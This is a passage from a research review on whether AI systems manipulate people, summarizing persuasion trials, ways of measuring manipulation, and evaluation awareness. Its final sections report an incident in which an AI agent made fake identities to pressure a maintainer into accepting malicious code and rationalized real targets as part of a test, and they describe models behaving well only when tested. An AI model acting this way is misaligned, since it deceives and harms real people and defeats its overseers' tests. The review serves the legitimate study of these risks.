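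It is also unclear what to disclose. As Carroll and colleagues note, people may not know how a system makes decisions, how developers trained it, or even that it is there. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies whether an interface that discloses manipulation during a conversation can counter the manipulation's effect on users' beliefs. It defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. The surgeon's objective may already be obvious to the patient, and disclosing it would not reveal the effect of the wording.

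Another test is whether people endorse the influence on reflection. Sunstein regards a justified feeling of betrayal afterward as a common mark of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much time to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterward whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking only afterward can miss an influence that changes the person's standards, because someone who has gradually come to hold extreme views will probably approve of them. People also can't object to an influence they never discover.

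Testing whether influence serves the person's own goals ignores the means. The exaggerating adviser passes this test easily, because its users want to answer correctly. The test also requires the influencer to know the person's goals, and Sunstein's main practical argument against manipulation is that outsiders usually know less about someone's situation and tastes than that person does. Even when the goal is clear, the method can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be doing the right thing overall, but an honest way to help would have been better.

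The most demanding test is whether the influence leaves people better able to decide. An adviser that explains why its advice deserves more weight could pass. The exaggerating adviser fails because it improves people's answers without teaching them anything true about when to trust it. But the test is too strict for ordinary help, since neither a pension default nor a reminder to take a tablet improves anyone's judgment. Manipulation can also pass, as when a teacher tricks a student into taking a course that improves the student's critical thinking.

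Disclosure is the best first test for an AI system that predicts people's errors, because it catches false reports that the other tests can miss when the results are good. The examples of the surgeon and the nagging friend show why it can't be the only test.

### Judging the process or the outcome

The definition of manipulation can determine whether a developer releases a system. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. On their view, manipulation always causes process harm, because it is an attempt to get around a person's ability to reason. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person believes or does and the change is bad for them.

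The exaggerating adviser is helpful in its outcome, since people's answers improved, but its method is manipulative because it misrepresents information to get around people's own judgment of how far to trust it. Developers would choose the exaggerating version if they optimized only for users' final accuracy, but would reject it if they required honest confidence reports.

A test of outcomes misses failed attempts at manipulation and any harm that nobody measured, such as the user going without a second opinion. A test of process may treat the pension and the worthless warranty alike. Akbulut and colleagues measured both and found that how often a model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how well it changed people's minds, so neither measurement can replace the other. Rules also differ in whether they consider outcomes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits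 certain manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it would probably allow an adviser that improved people's answers by exaggerating its confidence.

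## Whether targeting biases makes AI more persuasive

A rule against exploiting biases reduces an AI system's influence only if exploiting them works better than other ways of persuading. A chatbot may also persuade people because it can supply many facts, writes fluently and answers every objection without getting tired. So a chatbot changing someone's mind isn't evidence that knowledge of human biases helped.

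To measure how much targeting biases adds to persuasion, researchers could randomly assign people to talk to the same model under one of four sets of instructions. The first would tell the model only to persuade. The second would also tell it to use techniques that exploit common biases. The third would add a prediction of how each person is likely to err. The fourth would replace that prediction with one made for someone else, to test whether the prediction has to be right. Suppose the first three versions raise support for a policy by 9, 10 and 13 points, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The general techniques would then add 1 point and the predictions another 3, while the first 9 points would come from everything else the model does. Existing trials cover only parts of this design.

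### Facts and psychological techniques

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports by far the largest of these trials. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models, which tried to move them toward a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how much each change to the model or its instructions added to the persuasive effect.

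| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Next-best rhetorical strategy | 1.37 |

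Size had a clear effect among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way. The effect wasn't reliable among models that companies had trained by their own methods, and two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The study compared each rhetorical strategy with a basic instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models given the basic instruction moved people by 8.34 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two psychological strategies did significantly worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks open questions and listens without judging.

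Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in effects across all conditions. But the claims became less accurate as the models made more of them. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims were probably a byproduct, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

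These results are evidence that a chatbot doesn't need psychological tricks to be persuasive. They are weaker evidence about whether targeting biases would make it more persuasive, because moral reframing and deep canvassing appeal to what the listener cares about rather than exploiting anchoring or loss aversion.

Choosing among candidate replies is closer to using a model of human choice to steer people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one version of the much larger GPT-4o.

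So predicting people's reactions increased influence, but it is unclear what the predictor had learned. The replies it chose added an average of 1.15 claims to a conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the open models gained. This is a rough estimate because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing strategies. The rest of the gain could come from making better arguments, using a better tone or exploiting biases, and the trial can't separate these.

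### Adding tactics to a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of psychological tactics. In the study, 233 people each talked with one of three AI agents about financial decisions, such as purchases, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. A neutral agent tried to benefit the user. A manipulative agent covertly tried to influence the user toward a hidden objective. A third agent also had hidden objectives, and could choose from a set of established psychological tactics during the conversation.

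The table shows the odds that a participant would rate the option the agent secretly promoted above the best one, as a multiple of the odds with the neutral agent.

| Decision | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 5.24 | 7.96 |
| Emotional | 5.52 | 5.71 |

Odds ratios make effects look larger than percentages do. Suppose 20 percent of people preferred the promoted option after talking to the neutral agent. For financial decisions, these ratios would then mean that 57 percent preferred it when the agent had a hidden aim, and 67 percent when it also used the tactics. For emotional decisions, the figures would be 58 and 59 percent. Most of the shift would come from the hidden aim. The extra ten points in financial decisions would matter, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size with fewer than 100 people per group. Sabour and colleagues found no clear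 evidence that the tactics helped overall. They also describe their scenarios as hypothetical and low-stakes, so people may have given their ratings little thought.

An agent told to push an option can flatter the user or invent a deadline even without a list of tactics, because its training data includes a lot of psychology. This trial therefore measured the added effect of giving an agent the list, which may be small even if the tactics work well.

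An experiment on Reddit suggests that models readily produce arguments of this kind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed the accounts' 1,532 comments with the help of a language model. About 44 percent used vivid cases as evidence of how common something is, and about 41 percent based claims about likelihood on how well something fit a stereotype or a story.

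Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether these comments changed more minds than the others. They also counted comments whose own reasoning was biased, and a biased argument doesn't necessarily trigger the same bias in its reader. Akbulut and colleagues found that more frequent use of manipulative techniques didn't consistently change more minds, which is another reason not to treat such counts as a measure of influence.

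### Knowing the person

Matching tactics to the listener could make them more effective, but the evidence is mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes four studies by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles worked better than non-personalized ones. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about the other person, but other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models received people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also nine demographic and political facts, but no version added more than one point.

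Tailoring a message to a wrong guess about the reader can also make it less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals that were generic, tailored to the reader's demographic group, or tailored to the wrong group. The correctly tailored appeals raised more than the generic ones in one of two studies. The wrongly tailored appeals consistently did worse than both.

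If a correct match adds 2 points and a wrong one subtracts 3, a persuader has to be right more than 60 percent of the time to gain anything, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. That accuracy is easy to reach when guessing someone's age group but much harder when predicting their biases, for which GPT-4.1 often gave the same prediction for everyone in a group.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuader benefits from knowing what its target knows and wants. The persuader had to get the target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and holding back others. In one condition, the persuader could see what the target already knew and valued. In the other, it had to ask or guess.

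When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 65 percent of the time with this information and 6 percent without it. Human persuaders succeeded 22 percent of the time with it and 29 percent without it. When people played the target, o3 succeeded 51 percent of the time without the information and did not do significantly better with it. Apparently it either persuaded people by other means, such as rhetoric, or succeeded because they volunteered what it needed to know.

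That experiment had only 78 conversations with o3 after exclusions, so it could easily have missed a real gain of 20 points. In both experiments with human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was significant only when the persuaders could see the information, so the information may have had some benefit. A prediction of someone's biases might also be more or less useful than this information, which concerned knowledge and values.

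*When Proxy Agents Disagree, Do Humans Mirror?* did use predictions about individuals. It built AI agents to represent particular people and selected the moral dilemmas on which those agents disagreed most. The people also disagreed about those dilemmas, which shows that a model of individuals can help someone choose what to show them. But it is easier to find questions that divide people than to change a person's answer.

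### Information can work through a bias

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives grounds to doubt that fact-heavy arguments succeed because people respond to good reasons. In its experiments, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people they faced, including elite competitive debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

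Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular person finds convincing, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The third explanation would mean that presenting many claims exploits a mental shortcut, so a finding that facts are more persuasive than psychological techniques doesn't show that appealing to reason works better than exploiting biases.

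In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people an AI system's answers and explanations. Some answers were wrong, and their explanations were designed to keep people's trust. Participants trusted these wrong answers nearly as much as correct answers with ordinary explanations. The misleading explanations worked best when they sounded like an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone rather than a flattering or emotional one, and reasoning that suited the subject. A style that didn't fit the subject sharply reduced trust.

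Trusting someone who sounds like an expert is usually a sensible shortcut, like judging that a hazy object is far away. A model can exploit this shortcut without a theory of biases or any information about the reader, by writing the way it has learned to write about medicine or business.

*The Illusion of Choice* reports a still larger effect on decisions. Researchers gave an AI system poisoned sources and told it to reframe the evidence strategically, which made people's decisions up to 50 percentage points less accurate. They used both methods together, so their result can't show how much of the harm came from each.

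### Signatures, donations and purchases

Psychological techniques look more useful when the goal is to get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, which required a name and an email address. Talking with a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and by 19.7 in the second trial, which compared eight strategies.

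| Strategy | Added signatures (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All techniques available | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Leading the person through increasingly specific commitments | 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to raise support for a petition but the least effective way to get people to sign it. Across the strategies, effects on support and effects on signing had a correlation of only 0.18, and only 0.05 in the first trial. Even the first trial had only 15 conditions, so these figures don't rule out a moderate relationship. Still, it is risky to assume that the strategy that best changes opinions is also the best at getting people to act.

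The second trial didn't test a model that was simply told to persuade, so it can't show how much the techniques added to what a model would do anyway. The first trial offers a hint, because instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200 raised signing by 13 points, while instructions to use information raised it by 12.

Not all of the techniques exploit an error. Making a plan can help people do something they already want to do, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who supported the petition from the start. Escalating commitments are more questionable because they rely on people's wish to appear consistent, but they did no better than planning.

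Relevant facts can also change behavior. In the trials against human experts, a model talked to people who could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Explaining what donations achieve was the model's only strategy, so the experiment doesn't show whether another would have done better. *Sensed but Not Told* describes other charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

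*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer people toward sponsored products. The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a large catalog, a fifth of which they had secretly designated as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time with a search engine that ranked those books higher, and 26.8 percent of the time with a chatbot that listed them first but described every book neutrally. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2 percent. Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to this chatbot reported noticing any bias.

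The chatbots chose their own tactics, and Salvi and colleagues examined which ones correlated with users choosing a sponsored book. The two strongest predictors were warning users about the other books and describing those books flatly and briefly. Connecting a sponsored book to the user's tastes also predicted success. Social proof, which emphasizes a product's popularity, was common but had no significant relationship with what people chose. These correlations may not be causal, because a chatbot may use more tactics on customers who are already easy to persuade.

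Another group talked to chatbots that had to persuade without being noticed. These chatbots used fewer of the tactics and persuaded 40.7 percent of people, 20.5 points less than the openly promotional version. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the tactics, the gap shrank to 8.8 points. This suggests that the tactics contribute a lot to an AI salesperson's success, although the most important ones describe the alternatives unfairly and require no prediction about the customer.

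### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, knowledge of biases has added little to AI persuasion so far. Explicit tactics had no clear benefit in Sabour and colleagues' trial, personal information added less than half a point in the largest experiments, and the strategies for getting signatures differed in effect by only a few points. Models seem to get most of their influence from having an aim and writing a lot in support of it.

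On the other reading, researchers haven't yet tested the capability that causes the most concern, which is predicting how a particular person will err. They gave models general techniques, demographic facts or stated opinions instead. Most of them also measured opinions, and the petition trials suggest that those results may not apply to actions. Using a model fitted to human responses, for example to choose replies, did increase influence. The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on people's choices also steered people strongly, though in simple games where the adversaries controlled every reward.

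The first reading better describes the systems tested so far. Whether it will remain true depends mainly on how accurately models can predict differences between people. Suppose a chatbot can present an argument in ten ways, and one person's reactions to them differ from the average person's with a standard deviation of 5 points. By the same formula as for ranking messages, choosing the version predicted to work best for that person adds r × 5 × 1.54 points on average, where r is the correlation between predicted and actual differences. With r at 0.2, about the correlation that digital twins reached for people's answers, the gain is 1.5 points. At 0.6, it would be 4.6 points, more than any change in the table from the largest trials. Even 0.2 may be too high for today's models, because predicting how a person will react to a change in presentation is harder than predicting their answer.

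It would also help to test models with tactics taken away instead of added, because a list of techniques will add little if a model already uses what it knows about biases. A trial could compare an unrestricted model with one that must avoid exploiting biases but may use as many facts and words. The difference in persuasiveness would measure how much influence a developer gives up by prohibiting these tactics.

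### Outside the paid survey

Participants in the large political trials were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues, who produced some of these results, question whether people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life, where they have other things to do and may not care much about politics. For mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. If a chatbot moves people by 10 points but only one person in 100 will talk to it, its average effect on the population is 0.1 points, the same as an advertisement that everyone sees and that moves them by 0.1 points.

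People in the 2025 trials could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so payment doesn't fully explain why they kept talking. However, they had agreed to take part in a study, so they may have been unusually willing to talk.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 trials, around 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable influence on a new decision about donating. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which found no clear overall difference between models and people, calls for studies that follow people over time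 in real settings.

A small lasting effect could still matter in a close election, and a brief one can be enough for a signature or a purchase, which counts even if the person has lost interest a week later. Shopping assistants also have less trouble getting people's attention, because customers come to them with something to buy. But the book buyers had little at stake, and only about a third in each group kept their book when they could exchange it for a dollar. Salvi and colleagues also observed only a single session, so they could not tell whether people who used such an assistant every week would come to trust it more or learn to discount its advice.

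## How to measure the capability

A model that can answer many questions about cognitive biases may still be unable to influence anyone. Chatbots can persuade people by presenting a large number of facts, without predicting their errors. Calling a model good at exploiting human error could mean any of five things, and each needs its own test.

| Quantity | Suitable test | What a high score would not show |
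|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of biases | Questions about named biases and classic problems | Whether the model can predict people in a new situation |
| Prediction | Forecasts of experiments with unpublished results | Whether acting on the forecasts would change what people do |
| Gain from selection | A trial comparing the message the model ranks first with messages picked at random | Whether the message works through a bias |
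| Efficacy | A trial in which people talk to a model that is trying to influence them | Whether the model would try without instructions |
| Propensity | A count of manipulative techniques in conversations like those of ordinary users | Whether the techniques work |

Knowledge of biases is the easiest capability to test and the least informative. A model trained on textbooks can explain anchoring and recite the results of the disease problem without being able to predict how strongly an anchor will affect the next customer. Predicting how people will respond is closer to what a manipulator needs, but its value depends on how much the available messages differ in effect.

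To measure the gain from selection, researchers need two groups of people. One group sees the message that the model ranks first, and each person in the other sees a message drawn at random from the same list. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers need about 14,000 people in each group to detect a one-point gain reliably. They need fewer if they also ask people for their opinions before they see the message.

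Efficacy is how much a system changes people's beliefs or actions when it tries to. It includes the effect of good arguments, so high efficacy isn't evidence of manipulation. Propensity is how often a system uses manipulative techniques, whether or not it is told to. A model that constantly uses fear appeals but never persuades anyone has high propensity and no efficacy.

### Efficacy and propensity in one study

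Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health. Participants first used a scale from 0 to 100 to say how much they supported a policy, how they would divide a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

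About a third of the participants, the control group, then read cards that favored one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In the instructed condition, Gemini's prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In the uninstructed condition, the prompt left these out and included instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

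Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. The first was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second was to give up some or all of a small bonus by donating it to a campaign group, investing it in the strategy they had chosen or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were invented.

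The table converts the results into percentages. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side the cards or Gemini promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, uninstructed | Gemini, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
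| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini changed more opinions than the cards did on policy and finance, whether or not its prompt called for manipulation. On health, it did so only when prompted to manipulate. Its effect on actions was smaller. More people signed petitions and invested their bonus after talking to Gemini, but the differences in donations and in all the health actions were small enough to be due to chance.

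Comparing Gemini with the cards makes its finance result look more exceptional than it is. Among people who already leaned toward the promoted option, the cards strengthened the opinions of 17 percent on finance and 58 percent on health. The figures for the instructed Gemini were 49 percent on finance and 59 percent on health. Gemini's advantage over the cards was therefore much larger on finance, even though it strengthened the opinions of a larger share of people on health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been more appealing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because of its safeguards on medical topics.

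The results also varied by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or give up money on policy and health, even though their opinions strengthened less often. On policy, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their opinions and to donate.

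Akbulut and colleagues sensibly warn that findings about manipulation in one country may not hold in another, but their comparisons between countries pooled people who talked to Gemini with people who read cards. The comparisons therefore show that people in different countries differ in how readily they change their minds or sign a petition. To test whether Gemini's influence also differed, the researchers would have to measure the difference in outcomes between the Gemini and card groups within each country, then compare those differences across countries.

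### Whether manipulative techniques tracked success

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity by having a language model check Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of replies in the instructed condition and 8.8 percent in the uninstructed one.

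The cues were more than three times as common in the instructed condition, but the share of people who changed sides on policy did not differ significantly (49 percent, compared with 46 percent in the other condition). Across all three subjects, the two versions of Gemini differed significantly in only 3 of 12 comparisons, and those 3 all concerned beliefs rather than actions.

People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't establish causation, because Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The researchers also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, so a few of the correlations may be due to chance.

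Cue counts are uncertain. The model that counted the cues was 95 percent accurate on expert-labeled examples that were clearly manipulative or clearly not, but it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time on a set of harder cases.

### Simulated people as test subjects

Trials with real people are slow and expensive, and ethics rules limit what researchers can try, so many have a language model play the person instead. When Akbulut and colleagues did this with Gemini, manipulative cues appeared in 64.5 percent of its replies in the instructed condition and 22.3 percent in the uninstructed one, more than twice the rates with real people. Some of the increase may have come from the prompts, which could be more adversarial when no real person would read the replies. Because simulated participants can change how the tested model behaves, they have to be realistic even when the test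 only counts what that model does.

It matters more when the simulated person's decisions are the result. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, studied whether a model can state accurate facts in a way that leads people to a bad decision. They define the cost of the wording as

R* − R

where R* is the expected payoff if a rational person used the information, and R is the expected payoff from what people decide after reading the model's text.

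The study began with 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each answered about six questions from the American medical licensing exam, read an AI system's analysis and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent, though on average 2.8 percent of responses changed from right to wrong. With GPT-5.1, 25.6 percent of responses changed from wrong to right and 2.4 percent from right to wrong. With the worst of the eight models, a small version of Llama, the figures were 15.1 and 6.6 percent.

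Cheng and colleagues classified participants' explanations for changing their answers, and the most common label was authority bias, at 58.9 percent. That label is questionable, because someone who gets fewer than half the questions right has good reason to defer to a model that gets 87 percent right, as GPT-5.1 did. The human experiment also didn't isolate the effect of wording, because nobody saw the same analysis in neutral language. People who started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3 percent of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6 percent of the time when the model was right, so some of the harm probably came from bad information.

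To isolate the effect of wording, Cheng and colleagues used simulated readers. They gave every model the same set of medical claims to present, then had DeepSeek-V3.1 read each presentation and answer the question in two roles. For one role, they told it to reason like a rational statistician. For the other, they told it that it had six biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and loss aversion, and described how each one works. After reading text by Llama-3.1-8B, the rational reader was right 80.1 percent of the time and the biased reader 74.0 percent. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 92.3 and 91.9 percent.

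These numbers are hard to interpret as the effect of wording. A rational reader with the same information should be about equally accurate whoever wrote the text, but its accuracy was 12 points lower with Llama's version than with GPT-5.1's. Llama probably left out or garbled some of the claims.

The larger problem is circularity. The biased reader makes the errors its prompt describes, in the way DeepSeek simulates people making them. Cheng and colleagues tested both readers on 60 simplified problems, each worded neutrally and in six ways meant to trigger a particular bias. The biased reader showed the targeted bias in 91 percent of neutral cases and 92 to 94 percent of the others, so the wording made almost no difference. The rational reader also showed the bias in 87 percent of neutral cases, so most of its answers there were not rational. The researchers point out that the gap between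 the readers widened under the biased wordings, but this was mainly because the rational reader showed less bias there.

Cheng and colleagues say they wanted an inexpensive probe and weren't trying to reproduce human decisions. But even in a probe, the simulated people have to respond to the things that affect real people. The test will pass a model that relies on false urgency if real people fall for it and simulated ones don't, and it will fail a harmless model if the simulated people give in to flattery that real people see through. These errors are especially hard to notice when the tested model and the simulated person come from similar training data, because both may reflect the same mistakes about people. A better check would test whether simulated readers change their answers on the same questions, and in the same direction, as the 162 people did.

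Simulated participants are more useful for preparing a human trial. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it on simulated participants. Twelve social scientists tried the tool on studies they knew and saw value in using it to understand a published procedure and to test a design before recruiting anyone. They also stressed that simulated results can't replace human evidence. Other work the paper cites found that results change with the persona, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

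### What a sound test needs

A sound test of prediction records the model's forecasts before anyone collects the data, so the model can't have memorized the results. The experiments should also include people unlike the students and online workers who supplied most of the published results. The digital twins' uneven accuracy shows that an average score can hide poor forecasts for some groups.

The score also needs a floor, such as the majority-choice baseline, and a ceiling, which is below 100 percent because people are inconsistent.

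For example, suppose each person favors one of two options and chooses it nine times out of ten. If researchers ask twice, people will give the same answer 82 percent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A forecaster who knew which option each person favored would be right 90 percent of the time, which is the ceiling. If the majority rule scores 70 percent and a model scores 75, the model has covered a quarter of the distance from 70 to 90. Dividing the model's score by the 82 percent repeat rate, as studies of digital twins have done, gives 91 percent and makes the model look nearly perfect.

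Sampling error also limits how closely forecasts of treatment effects can correlate with measured effects. Researchers can estimate this limit by running the same set of experiments twice. If the two sets of measured effects correlate at 0.64, even perfect forecasts of the true effects would correlate at only 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with either set.

A test of dual use also needs a helpful task that matches the harmful one. Cheng and colleagues' human experiment is a partial example because it counted switches to right and wrong answers on one scale, but all of its AI systems were meant to help. A full test would randomly assign the same model to help or mislead people, with and without a prediction of each person's likely error. The table shows invented results for a question that half of people answer correctly without advice.

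| Share who answer correctly | Model tries to help | Model tries to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Without predictions | 60% | 40% |
| With predictions | 63% | 33% |

In this example, the model moves people by 10 points without predictions, whether it is helping or harming them. Predictions add 3 points when it helps and 7 when it harms, so a developer would have reason to worry about the ability to predict biases in particular. Separate studies of a helpful tutor and a manipulative salesman couldn't support that conclusion, because the people, stakes and outcomes would all differ.

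Even a matched test doesn't settle how to weigh benefits against harms. One fatal error can outweigh many small improvements, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues accept this limit and use small, staged losses as an indicator of larger ones.

### Why propensity is hardest to measure

To test a model's ability, researchers can tell it to try its best. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that alignment tests have to determine whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity. That depends on the situation, and there are far more situations than anyone can test.

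Rare behavior is also easy to miss. If manipulation doesn't appear in 300 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A model that manipulates only a few vulnerable people, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do, could look almost harmless in a test with typical users.

More test conversations would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help if the model behaves differently in tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites work by OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group Apollo Research showing that leading models can reliably distinguish tests from real use, and that some of them reason about how to respond strategically. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign during a test and act differently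 once people are using it.

Suppose a model uses manipulative techniques in 9 percent of ordinary conversations but only 1 percent of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90 percent of the test conversations, the measured rate will be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 percent, a fifth of the rate in ordinary conversations. This problem affects measurements of efficacy less when testers openly ask the model to persuade, although a model could still hold back on purpose.

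Suspicion can also make behavior worse, because a model may feel free to harm people it takes for fictional. An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to determine the effect of suspicion. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge with internet access on and some safeguards off. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code, but a human reviewer refused.

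Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The fake accounts made one agent look like several people who agreed, which resembles the pressure to conform that Akbulut and colleagues counted. But the attempt failed, so it is evidence of propensity, not efficacy. It also doesn't show that the model had predicted a particular bias in the maintainer.

The incident doesn't give a reliable rate either. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, included unauthorized actions, but the runs weren't independent because later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

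AISI also couldn't establish when the agent understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that can convince itself that real people are fictional is also dangerous outside tests.

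Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. Both explanations predict a good test score and differ only in what they predict about conversations with real users.

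## How to monitor and restrict its use

A model that passes a safety test may still manipulate people, so testing can't be the only safeguard. Developers could also limit what a model learns, hold back its release, refuse certain requests, warn users during conversations, or check what users end up choosing. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) made an early attempt to match the ways AI persuades people with countermeasures, though they meant their list only as a starting point. The measures have to deal with two different problems: chatbots that manipulate the people they are talking to, and people who privately use a model to work out what to show others.

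### Keeping human weaknesses out of training data

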